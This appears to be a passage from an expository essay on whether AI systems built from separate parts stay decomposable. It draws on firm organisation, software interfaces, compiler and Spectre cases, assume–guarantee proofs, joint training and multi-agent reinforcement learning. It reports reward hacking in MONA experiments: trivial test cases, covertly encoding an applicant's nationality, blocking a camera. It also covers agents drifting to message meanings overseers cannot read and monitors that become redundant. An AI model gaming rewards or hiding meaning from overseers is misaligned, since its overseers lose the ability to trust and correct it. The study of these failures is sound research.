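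Norms and reputation, which an interface doesn't record, also help hold firms together. Nine of the unmirrored organizations that did well in Colfer and Baldwin's review relied on *relational contracts*, understandings that last because each side values the continuing relationship. Toyota, Honda and Nissan taught their suppliers their own methods and set clear rules for sharing the financial gains. Apple committed to buying parts from the manufacturer SCI for three years, and the unenforceable sections of their contract seem to have helped each company learn how the other behaved. An AI part that starts afresh with every task has no future dealings to protect. Developers could give it a lasting memory. A model trained on human writing may also have already picked up some cooperative habits, but it isn't clear how well those habits would survive hard training on a narrow score.

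The risk of being fired also discourages employees from gaming incentives in the most extreme ways, such as offering absurd discounts to earn sales commissions. Developers can replace an AI part that misbehaves, but this restrains the part only if it takes replacement into account or if the process that selects new versions detects the misbehaviour. Without such a restraint, an AI part might pursue a flawed target further than most employees would.

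In other respects, AI parts should be easier to manage than employees. Developers choose what they train a part to do, even if it learns something else, while managers cannot change the ambitions employees bring to work. Developers can also repeat a situation exactly, whereas Safelite could not put the same installers through the same month under both pay schemes. A developer can run two AI parts together a thousand times, vary how strongly one optimizes, and record how much the other's behaviour changes, a measurement missing from the research on firms.

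## What software shows about leaking interfaces

Software engineers can trace the links between parts far more completely than managers can, because a program can scan source code and list every call from one component to another. They have also spent more than fifty years writing interfaces to keep components apart. Their experience shows what happens when many people rely on an interface and when a very good optimizer works behind one.

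### Information hiding

The classic advice on where to draw boundaries comes from the computer scientist David Parnas. His paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program that makes an index. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end and prints all the resulting versions, called circular shifts, in alphabetical order. From "weak links matter" it would also produce "links matter weak" and "matter weak links".

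Most programmers would divide the work by processing step. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifts, another sorts them and another prints them. All of these modules work directly on the same stored tables, so their programmers must know the tables' format. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module contains the details of how the program stores text, and other modules ask it for a particular character of a particular word. Parnas calls this principle *information hiding*. The table shows how many modules a programmer would have to alter after changing each of five decisions:

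| Decision that changes | Divided by processing step | Divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping every line in memory | All | 1 |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | 1 |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them in full | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting the whole list at once | At least 2 | 1 |

Parnas points out that the two versions could be identical once assembled into running code. Information hiding is a form of structural modularity, so it limits how far a programmer's change spreads through the design but not how strongly the modules affect each other when the program runs.

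Hiding decisions also slows programs down, because modules must keep calling each other for information they could otherwise read directly. Parnas suggested a tool that would merge separately written modules into efficient code, in which the boundaries might no longer be clear. Modern optimizing compilers do much of this merging.

### Counting what a change can reach

To study how far changes can spread in large programs, researchers use a *design structure matrix*, a table with one row and one column for each component. A mark in row i, column j means component i depends on component j, for example because i calls a function in j. A change to j may force a change to i, and then to whatever depends on i.

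*Propagation cost* is the share of all pairs of components in which a change to one could reach the other, directly or through a chain. Suppose file A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | direct | indirect | indirect |
| B | – | itself | direct | indirect |
| C | – | – | itself | direct |
| D | – | – | – | itself |

The chain fills 10 of the 16 cells, counting each file as reaching itself, so its propagation cost is 62.5 per cent. The effect of adding or removing one link depends heavily on where it is. If a programmer cuts the middle link, between B and C, only 6 cells remain filled and the propagation cost falls to 37.5 per cent. If the programmer instead keeps the chain and makes D depend on A, the files form a cycle in which every file can affect every other, and the propagation cost rises to 100 per cent.

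MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin used these matrices in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) to compare the Linux operating system, an open-source project, with the Mozilla web browser, which began as proprietary software. Linux was significantly more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Developers then redesigned Mozilla, and the new version was more modular than both the old one and Linux. This suggests that much of the original coupling wasn't necessary for a web browser, and that people can remove coupling when they try.

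The same researchers later compared pairs of products that do similar jobs. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, matched software from large volunteer communities with software from small, close-knit teams, mostly inside companies. They measured both propagation cost and the share of possible direct links that each program contained:

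| Product | Direct links, community | Direct links, team | Propagation cost, community | Propagation cost, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 1.4% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 0.5% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 1.6% | 1.4% | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 0.6% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 24.8% |
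| Database | 0.9% | 1.9% | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The community's product had the lower propagation cost in every pair, by up to a factor of six. The number of direct links explains only part of this difference. The team's spreadsheet had proportionally fewer direct links than the community's, but more than twice the propagation cost. The team's database consisted of many very small modules, so its architect might have thought it more modular than the community's. MacCormack and colleagues say that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular.

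The results fit the mirroring hypothesis in that loosely connected people wrote loosely connected software, but there are two possible reasons. Members of a close-knit team can make a product run faster by using what they know about each other's modules, which adds links. Or volunteers may join only those projects whose code they can understand a piece at a time, so that only modular projects grow large. If the first explanation is right, developers seeking performance will weaken the boundaries between modules whenever they can see across them, and an AI coding agent that reads the whole program can see across all of them. The study can't separate the two explanations because it covers only five kinds of product, all chosen partly because their code was available.

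Large dependency cycles are normal in software. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) analysed 1,286 releases of 17 applications and found that most had one dominant group of files in which every file depends, directly or indirectly, on every other. In an early version of Mozilla, this group contained 33 per cent of the files. The group, the files that depended on it and the files it depended on together made up 73 per cent. Members of such groups are often scattered across several modules, which makes the groups hard for an architect to find. A system without cycles automatically meets the small-gain condition for safety, but most of these programs have a large cycle. This doesn't show that the programs are unstable, because a cycle of design dependencies need not carry any feedback when the program runs.

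Propagation cost also gives every link the same weight and counts everything a change could reach, whether or not the change actually reaches it. The researchers could count only the links that appear in source code.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Parnas concluded that he had made a design error in his own interface by specifying the order in which the module would list the circular shifts. This ruled out a simpler version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start. But even if he had left the order out of the interface, it might still have become hard to change. If the module had always listed the shifts in the same order, another programmer could have noticed and relied on it.

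Engineers call this problem *Hyrum's law*, after Hyrum Wright, a Google software engineer who found that even simple changes to a library caused failures in distant systems. According to the law, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behaviour of the system behind it, whatever the documentation promises. For example, callers may come to need a certain speed that nobody guaranteed.

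The more users an interface has, the more likely it is that at least one relies on some accidental behaviour. If each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent with a hundred users, 63 per cent with ten thousand, and over 99.99 per cent with a hundred thousand. A single part can have the same effect as many users if it searches widely, as Thompson's evolutionary algorithm did.

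Studies of package ecosystems, the public libraries of reusable code that most software uses, give some idea of how often interfaces fail in ordinary use. Most ecosystems use *semantic versioning*, a numbering scheme for releases in which a major release may break programs that use the package, but a minor or patch release should not.

Hassnain (2026), in *CratesBump*, checked a random sample of Rust package releases. An automatic tool compared the public interfaces of successive versions, and Hassnain read the code behind every problem it flagged. At least 14.9 per cent of minor releases and 8.7 per cent of patch releases broke the public interface. The sample had only about a hundred releases of each kind, so the true rate for minor releases could plausibly be between 9 and 23 per cent. An earlier study, using a different method, found a rate of 3.2 per cent among the thousand most-downloaded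 packages, so popular packages may do better. Hassnain also cites a study of the Go language which found that 28.6 per cent of non-major upgrades break the interface.

These are broken promises, which is a different failure from Hyrum's law. The tool checks only the listed interface, so it can't detect when a function keeps its name and inputs but starts returning different results. Such changes seem to be more common. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies. One of them classified 1,519 breaking changes in JavaScript packages, and 68.1 per cent of these altered behaviour while leaving the interface's form intact. In one Python machine-learning library, a new default setting raised an example model's accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 but produced no error message, so another program calibrated to the old model's output would have had no warning.

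The review also has evidence that bears more directly on Hyrum's law. Fixing a bug sometimes breaks other people's programs because they had come to depend on it. About 4.8 per cent of the Java projects in one study used functions that the library's maintainers had marked as internal, and updates broke 20.6 per cent of these projects, compared with 11.58 per cent overall. Chen and colleagues conclude that the evidence confirms the law. It does show that people depend on behaviour nobody promised them, but no study could show that they depend on *every* observable behaviour.

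Other figures in the review support Simon's view that most links are weak. On average, other libraries never use 87 per cent of the public functions in a Java package. Breaking changes affect only 7.9 per cent of the projects that could be exposed to them, partly because many developers avoid updating. Version numbers also help when maintainers use them honestly. Hassnain examined about 570,000 early-stage Rust releases whose numbers did signal a break, and found that only 2.2 per cent of the links from other packages would have accepted the new version automatically. The listed interface therefore prevents many accidents, and most of those that still happen involve what it leaves out or what maintainers fail to declare.

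Engineers can discourage others from relying on behaviour that an interface doesn't promise by deliberately varying that behaviour. Go's designers randomized the order in which the language steps through a map (a table of keys and values), so that programmers would notice at once if their code relied on a fixed order. Like Thompson's proposal to score circuits on several chips, this helps only with behaviours that somebody has thought to vary.

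### Compilers that deleted safety checks

Package users usually acquire hidden dependencies by accident. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, searches systematically for ways to make those instructions run faster, and it can use any freedom the interface leaves.

The C programming language leaves the results of some operations undefined. Programmers are supposed to avoid these operations, and if a program performs one anyway, the compiled program may do anything. A compiler may therefore assume that situations involving an undefined operation never occur.

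Suppose a program adds the length of a message to a memory address. To guard against very large lengths, the programmer checks whether the sum has wrapped around to a smaller number. C leaves this kind of wrap-around undefined, so the compiler can assume it never happens. The compiler therefore deletes the check, along with the code that would have rejected the message. A reviewer who reads the source code still sees a safety check, and a tester who runs a version compiled without optimization may see it work.

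In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (2013), Xi Wang and colleagues at MIT built a tool that finds code a compiler could remove only by assuming that undefined operations never occur. They used it to find 160 new bugs in systems including the Linux kernel and the Postgres database, and developers confirmed and fixed them. The tool also flagged at least one suspicious fragment in about 40 per cent of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in a version of Debian. Not every such fragment is dangerous, and the programs may run correctly for years.

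Programs that break the language's rules may also stop running correctly without anybody editing them. Wang's team compared a dozen compilers and found that newer versions tended to discard more of the rule-breaking code than older ones. A check that used to work could disappear because the optimizer behind the interface had become stronger, even though the program and the language standard hadn't changed. This is the clearest example so far of stronger optimization creating an effect that the designers had assumed wouldn't occur. The compiler's developers could correctly reply that the programmers had broken the rules first. Some projects, including the Linux kernel, now instruct compilers not to use some of the optimizations the rules allow, giving up some speed for a stricter interface.

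### Processors that kept their contract and leaked data

The interface between a processor and its software is the *instruction set*, which defines what each instruction does to the values the processor stores. It generally doesn't specify how long an instruction takes, which leaves engineers free to make chips faster.

One way they do so is *speculative execution*. When a program reaches a fork whose direction depends on data that hasn't arrived, the processor predicts the direction and works ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, leaving every value the instruction set covers as it would have been without the extra work.

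But the discarded work can change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and this affects how long later operations take. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher et al., 2018) showed that a program could infer data it had no permission to read by measuring these times. The problem affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM, and so most of the world's computers and phones.

Speculative execution had been common since the 1990s, and researchers already knew that timing, an unlisted channel, could reveal secrets. But for about two decades they missed what the two made possible together. Engineers made each generation of chips faster and buyers rewarded speed, so the selection worked much like an outer process that scores only one quantity, even though no single chip ran a search for this effect. Software makers and chip designers have since added barriers that limit speculation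 in sensitive places, which again reduces speed somewhat.

Unlike the deleted safety checks, this leak does no harm until someone tries to read the signal. It shows that hard optimization can open a strong channel between parts that look isolated. It doesn't show that ordinary parts will use the channel, which depends on whether doing so raises their scores.

### Proofs that hold however hard a part optimizes

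Defenders of decomposition can answer both cases with *assume–guarantee* proofs, which don't depend on weak optimization or even on weak coupling. In these proofs, each part has a contract that guarantees certain behaviour as long as the part's surroundings meet the contract's assumptions. If every assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees, the guarantees hold for the whole system. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published an early rule for such proofs in 1981.

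For example, suppose programs P and Q share 100 gigabytes of memory. P guarantees to use at most 60 at each step, assuming that Q has used at most 40 at every earlier step. Q guarantees to use at most 40, assuming that P has used at most 60 at every earlier step. The proof that they never run out goes step by step:

1. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so neither assumption can have failed, and both programs stay within their limits.
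2. If both have stayed within their limits up to some step, both assumptions hold for the next step, so both stay within their limits again.
3. Therefore the total never exceeds 100.

Each program relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular, because each promise depends only on the other program's earlier behavior. If P instead promised to stay within its limit only when Q was doing so at the same moment, and Q promised the same about P, both could exceed their limits together without breaking either promise.

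This proof holds however P chooses its actions. It covers every option that uses at most 60 gigabytes, whereas a test covers only a sample, so a wider search can't find an option within the limit that the proof missed. P can also react strongly to everything Q does, as long as it stays within the limit. Loop gain then doesn't matter for the total, although it could still matter for anything the contract leaves out.

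There is good evidence that this works for real optimizers. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its compiled programs behave as their source code specifies. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Xuejun Yang and colleagues, 2011) tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested produced wrong code for some valid program, but in CompCert such errors came only from parts that the proof didn't cover. CompCert optimizes less aggressively than its main competitors, partly because the proofs take so much work.

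### Whether the contract covers everything

The proofs hold only if the contract includes every behaviour and channel that matters, and the compiler and processor cases relate to this condition differently. CompCert's guarantee covers only programs that avoid undefined operations, so it would not have protected the deleted safety checks. In those programs, the compiler met its guarantee, but the programmers violated the assumption it depended on. A complete assume–guarantee proof would have exposed the mistake, because it requires proving that the program avoids undefined operations, and that step would have failed. The case is therefore a strong argument for checking assumptions and only a weak one against the method.

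Spectre is more troubling because the processors met their specification and the software could meet its own. An engineer could write a flawless proof in terms of the instruction set and the data would still leak, because the proof would not account for timing. In 2013, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with unusually thorough proofs, proved that it keeps separate programs' information apart, but acknowledged that the result did not cover timing.

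A proof can't establish that its list of channels is complete, because it is about a model of the system, and a channel missing from the list is also missing from the model. The simulation of Layzell's evolved oscillator had the same weakness. After Spectre, researchers began writing contracts that specify what a processor may reveal through timing. These contracts are an improvement, but they cover a channel that people had already discovered.

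Engineers can also reduce how much the contract has to list. If a part returns every answer exactly ten seconds after the request, the delay carries no information to its neighbours, and nobody needs to understand why the part's running time varies. If two parts run on separate machines, they can't affect each other through a shared cache. Both measures reduce efficiency. A part that usually finishes in one second but occasionally needs ten would have to take ten every time, and a developer under pressure to improve performance would be tempted to remove the added delay.

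For AI parts, someone must also make the guarantee true. CompCert's developers could prove theirs because they wrote the compiler to be provable, but nobody knows how to prove much about what a large language model will output. A simpler program around the model can enforce some guarantees. For example, it can refuse any request for more than 60 gigabytes, whatever the model is trying to do, and the proof about P and Q then holds. This works for quantities that a simple program can measure, such as memory, spending and message length. It can't guarantee that a plan deceives nobody, which is what Dai's planner and executor would need. It also can't remove what two models have in common before either one runs, such as their training data.

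## Training the parts together and keeping them apart

A contract between two programs covers how they behave once they are running, but AI parts can come to depend on each other earlier, during training. Training adjusts a part to whatever surrounds it, so a part trained alongside others learns to fit them, including their mistakes.

### How one score entangles two parts

Suppose a driving system has two parts. The first estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the second adds a correction and then decides when to brake. Initially, the estimate is 4 metres too short and the correction is zero. The developers train both parts to minimize the same penalty, the squared final error (b + c)², where b is the estimator's error and c is the correction. A small change in b affects the penalty as much as the same change in c, so training moves both equally and stops at b = −2 and c = 2.

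| | Estimator's error (m) | Correction (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| After training together | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Perfect new estimator, old second part | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Perfect new estimator, retrained second part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After joint training the pair makes no errors, although neither part does what its interface describes. An inspector who checks the estimator alone will find that it is off by 2 metres, even though the system as a whole works. If the developers then replace it with a perfect estimator, the system will overestimate the distance to the car ahead by 2 metres and brake late. Monitoring the messages between the parts would not reveal the problem, because each message is still a single number in metres.

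A shared score also does not determine what messages mean. If a sender has ten messages for ten situations, all 3,628,800 ways to pair them score equally well, as long as the receiver has learned the same pairing. Language models start out using English words with their ordinary meanings, but a score that counts only results does not favor keeping those meanings when others would work slightly better. For example, "looks fine" could come to mean that the sender ran out of time, if the receiver has learned to redo the work whenever it reads those words.

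Joint training also couples the parts slowly. Each round lets every part respond to what the others did in the previous round, so an engineer who measures the parts between rounds could find them almost independent and miss how they shape each other over months. Under Simon's second proposition, each part depends in the long run only on the aggregate behaviour of the others. In the driving system, however, the second part has adapted to a specific error made by one neighbour.

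### Entanglement without joint training

Training the parts separately does not prevent this. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described their trouble maintaining products built from learned models, and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". If one of a model's many input signals changes, retraining may alter the weight the model gives to all the others.

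Sculley's group also described *correction cascades*. A team needs a model for one problem, and an existing model solves a slightly different one, so the team trains a small second model to correct the first one's output. Another team then corrects the second model's output, and so on. Eventually, improving any one model may make the whole system worse. Models can also become entangled without exchanging data. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them, each learns from clicks that the other influenced. The 2015 paper is based on engineers' experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

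In the driving example, retraining the second part repaired everything. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) examined in *Fixes That Fail* whether retraining is always enough. They considered systems in which models pass their outputs forward without loops and each model has its own fixed test. They call a change a *self-defeating improvement* if a new version of one model does better on its test but a model that uses its output does worse on its own test, even after being retrained.

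To explain how this can happen, they compared the error of the downstream model (the one receiving the output) with the lowest error any model could achieve from the original data. They divided the difference into three terms:

- *Upstream error* is what remains even with the best conceivable downstream model, because the upstream model has lost or distorted information.
- *Approximation error* is the extra error from restricting the downstream model to a certain type, such as classifiers that separate two groups with a straight line.
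- *Estimation error* is the extra error from training on limited data with an imperfect method.

An improvement is self-defeating if the sum rises, whichever term is responsible. With invented figures in percentage points:

| | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | 3 | 1 |
| Approximation error | 2 | 5 |
| Estimation error | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

Here the new model passes on better information, but the downstream model can't use it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an upstream model that places points on a plane. The improved version puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line separates the two groups of points less well than before. In another illustration, a curve could separate the improved points, but the downstream model has only six training examples and doesn't find it.

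Upstream error can also rise if the two models are tested on different things. Suppose an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by making its internal descriptions of all dogs nearly identical. The image model does better on its own test, but a second model that uses those descriptions to tell breeds apart no longer gets the information it needs.

### When two good parts become too similar

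When a downstream model relies on two upstream models, improving one of them can also make the downstream model's results worse, because the best version of each upstream model depends on the other. For example, two monitors check 100 fraudulent payments. Monitor A catches numbers 1 to 50, monitor B catches numbers 31 to 100, and a third part blocks any payment that either flags. Together they catch all 100. The developers then replace A with a monitor that catches 70, but these are the same 70 that B already catches. Tested alone, the new monitor catches 20 more payments than the old one, but the system now misses 30. Retraining the part that combines the flags can't help, because neither monitor gives it any information about payments 1 to 30.

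Wu's group calls this kind of loss *upstream compatibility error*. It matters for safety designs that use several critics, such as Drexler's, because upgrading each critic separately might make them more alike, and a test of one critic's accuracy can't detect that.

### Cars and pedestrians

Wu's group also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic vision system for self-driving cars. The first model compares images from two cameras and estimates each point's *disparity*, the shift in its position between the images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so the system can convert disparity into distance. A second model then finds cars in the resulting three-dimensional picture, and a third finds pedestrians.

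The researchers trained the first model in two ways, either to minimize errors in distance or to minimize errors in disparity. They tested both versions on disparity, and the second did better, with an average error of 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then retrained the detectors on each version's output, using two types of detector. The scores below are average precision out of 100, so higher is better:

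| Detector | Cars, old model | Cars, improved model | Pedestrians, old model | Pedestrians, improved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 43.0 | 43.1 |

Frustum PointNet's score on pedestrians was the only one that didn't fall, but its bird's-eye-view score on pedestrians fell from 50.5 to 48.3.

Car detection probably suffered because most cars are far away. The new model is more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that. This doesn't explain the pedestrian results, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model is better. But the pedestrian detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new model helped both detectors, raising Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to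 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1.

The drops for cars are small, and whether the second model is an improvement depends on the test. Someone who cared about distance might never have preferred it. The study also covers only one swap in one system, and it notes that better upstream models often do help downstream ones. Even so, it is direct evidence that a part can do better on its own test while the whole system does worse.

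To limit the damage, Wu's group suggests standardizing each model's outputs, for example by calibrating its stated confidence. This makes outputs more predictable from version to version, but it couldn't help detect the 30 payments that both fraud monitors miss.

### Training teams of language models

Those vision models trained one at a time, but researchers now also train several language models as a team, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it led to a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works on the subject and its background. Ten of them use a reward that the whole team shares, 15 combine shared and individual rewards, and four use only individual rewards. Zhang selected the works by hand, so these counts don't show how common each approach is in the field.

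Training models together can improve results. In MAPoRL, a 2025 method that the survey covers, several models answer a question separately and then discuss it over several rounds. A verifier scores the answers and the discussion, with extra credit for correcting or persuading other models. In the MAPoRL experiments, training models individually was not enough to produce effective collaboration. Training them together improved their joint performance, including on types of problem they hadn't trained on. But the method directly rewards coupling, because a model earns credit for changing another model's answer.

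A shared reward is also a poor guide to what each agent did. If 100 agents contribute equally and independently to a team's score, each agent's behaviour accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in that score. Training then reinforces whatever an agent did when the team did well, including habits that worked only because of what a teammate was doing. Researchers can assign credit more precisely by estimating how the result would have differed if one agent had sent a different message. Zhang found only one method, C3, that does this explicitly for individual messages.

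It is less clear how far companies train deployed teams this way. Zhang treats Moonshot AI's Kimi models as the clearest public example of trained coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding agents work in parallel but don't publicly disclose whether they train the agents to coordinate.

### Whether competition merges the parts

If training parts together improves results, developers may eventually stop keeping them separate. Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that competition would push them in this direction. In his view, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

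Ngo's first reason was that many complex tasks don't split neatly. While writing the essay, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly, and found it hard to see how one service could do that while another did the writing. Ngo accepted that an advanced system might have internal components, but argued that requiring roles and interfaces people can understand would make it uncompetitive. People also use mostly the same mental abilities for every task, so it may be more efficient to build those abilities once. Finally, if a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The separate systems could then merge into one that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value.

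Drexler's answer to this line of argument was that developers in practice start with the pieces, such as a vision system and a planner, and combine them to do broader tasks. Critics instead picture a single general system and ask what would be lost by dividing it. *End-to-end training*, which uses one score to train everything between input and output, works well for one task, but a general system has many tasks and therefore many different ends. Drexler doubted that training a single system would be the best way to get both skilful driving and witty conversation.

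Drexler also argued that focused components can be more reliable than one system trained for a single job. Children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system that learns only from driving may model that behavior poorly. A component that had learned about people in many settings, including playgrounds, could model it better.

These arguments support reusing skills, but they don't require weak coupling. Drexler adds that components can be "distinct, yet deeply integrated" in their algorithms and internal representations. Such a component has its own job, but engineers may not be able to test or replace it without disturbing the others. Suppose a translator, a keyboard's spelling corrector and a text classifier all use one language model and send their errors back to train it. Each service keeps a clear task, but training gradually adjusts the shared model to suit particular combinations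 of the three.

Shah later suggested that both sides could be right at different times. Given enough data, computing power and model capacity, an end-to-end system will beat a structured one on the kind of task it trained on, but harder tasks need more of all three. Structured systems therefore handle the hardest tasks anyone can do at a given time, and end-to-end systems gradually take over those tasks while developers build new structures for harder ones. On this view, developers would keep decomposing systems but no particular boundary would last, so a safety case that relies on one would eventually stop being valid.

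Developments since 2019 fit neither side perfectly. Foundation models have taken over many specialist jobs, as Ngo's argument about reusing abilities would suggest. But developers often run many copies of a model, each with its own instructions and working memory, so the system is divided into parts only when it runs.

### What happened in other industries

In a 2002 paper on a similar question about products, the business scholar Clayton Christensen and his co-authors Matt Verlinden and George Westerman argued that integrated designs win while a product isn't yet good enough for its customers. A firm that controls every component can adjust them all to each other and get more performance than standard interfaces allow. Once most customers have more performance than they need, they care more about price, speed of delivery and choice, and firms that specialize in single components tend to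 win. For example, IBM designed most of what went into its mainframes, while the later personal computer industry combined processors, operating systems and disk drives from different companies.

An industry can also move back towards integration. *The Power of Integrality* (Sebastian Fixson and Jin-Kyu Park, 2008) describes an example from the bicycle industry. In the early 1980s, cyclists could combine gear levers, derailleurs and chains from different makers. Shimano then designed these components as one system so that the lever clicked into position for each gear, a benefit that the standard interfaces had blocked. Shimano went on to dominate the market.

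If AI follows this pattern, boundaries should last longest in routine work that existing systems already do well enough, such as matching invoices to orders. They should be weakest where customers still pay for every improvement. The systems there are likely to be the most capable ones, which are the main concern of safety proposals. The evidence comes mainly from industry histories, though, and it is easier to say afterwards that a product had become good enough than to predict it. A law or a customer's safety requirements could also give developers a reason to keep a boundary that reduces performance.

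### Charging for messages

The downside of keeping parts apart depends on the method. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (2020), an early attempt by Tonghan Wang and colleagues, used Simon's term. They trained teams of simple agents to act alone most of the time and communicate only when it helped.

A *value function* estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The method builds the team's value function from one function per agent, each based on that agent's observations and the messages it has received. During training, the agents try to increase both the team's reward and, for each message, I − βH. I measures how much an observer can learn from the message about the action the receiver will choose, H measures how unpredictable the message is, and β sets how heavily unpredictability is penalized.

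For example, an agent that sends each of four messages equally often has an H of 2 bits. If it sends "nothing to report" 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three 1 per cent of the time, H falls to about 0.24 bits. The common message carries almost no information, so the developers can drop it. In small battles from the video game StarCraft, Wang's group could cut more than 80 per cent of the communication without reducing performance.

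The method reduces communication more than it reduces coupling, so this result doesn't show that the agents can be separated with almost no loss. The term I rewards messages that strongly affect what the receiver does, so the few that remain may each cause a large change. The agents also share one reward while they train. Two of them could learn that one always attacks from the left and the other from the right, and they would then depend on each other without exchanging a message. An engineer who counted messages would conclude that the team was nearly decomposable, even though either agent might fail with a different partner.

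### Optimizing one step at a time

The steps of a long task can become entangled, just as separate models can. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) to try to prevent an agent's early steps from adapting to what would make its later steps score well.

In one of their experiments, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for valid, correct test cases, but not for covering the problem thoroughly. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the first step with rewards from the second, so the model learned to write correct test cases that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

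MONA trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. To see the difference, suppose either kind of test case earns 1 point immediately. Thorough tests lead to 6 points for the code and trivial ones to 10, while an overseer gives 5 points of approval to thorough tests and 1 to trivial ones:

| | Ordinary total | MONA total |
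|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Trivial tests | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests over thorough ones, and MONA reverses this. It does so even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick, as long as the overseer has no reason to think that trivial tests will be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but none to control later states or rewards. In their programming experiment, the MONA agent earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote much better code. They also tested a language model that could secretly encode an applicant's nationality while reviewing loans, and a simple simulated agent that could block a camera to score twice. In each setting, ordinary training led to the exploit and MONA did not.

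MONA removes the reward for exploiting the coupling between steps but leaves the coupling itself intact, because the code still has to pass whatever tests the model writes. The approval must also not depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar's group let it depend on them, multi-step exploits could return even though the agent still optimized only one step. Developers could also bring the exploits back by training ten agents with MONA and keeping the one with the best final results, much like the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' cooperation game.

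An agent trained with MONA is unlikely to learn good strategies if the overseer can't see their point. Farquhar's group gives the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which top players thought was a mistake but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had no reason to learn it. In the programming experiment, the overseer's foresight was good enough that performance improved. MONA should reduce performance more where people's understanding is worse. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as flattering the overseer.

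### Freezing the sub-agents

A developer can also train one part and leave the rest fixed. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI describes a coordinating model that splits a task, creates sub-agents and gives each a piece to work on in parallel. The sub-agents are copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. Moonshot trains only the coordinator, which receives the sub-agents' answers as observations, much like the results of a web search. The sub-agents keep separate working memories and return only the relevant results to the coordinator.

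Moonshot says it doesn't train everything together because credit is hard to assign and joint training is unstable. Credit is hard to assign because some sub-agents can fail even when the final answer is correct, or do well when it is wrong.

The coordinator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (sub-agents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + quality of the final result

Without the first term, the coordinator tends to settle into doing everything itself. But it can exploit that term by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

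Time also counts, but only the slowest sub-agent's time in each stage. If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps, one for the coordinator and 40 for the slowest sub-agent. Splitting the same 60 steps evenly would bring the total down to 21. The coordinator therefore has an incentive to learn how long its sub-agents take on different jobs.

The swarm outperformed a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks:

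| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard research questions) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm tests | 41.6 | 58.3 |

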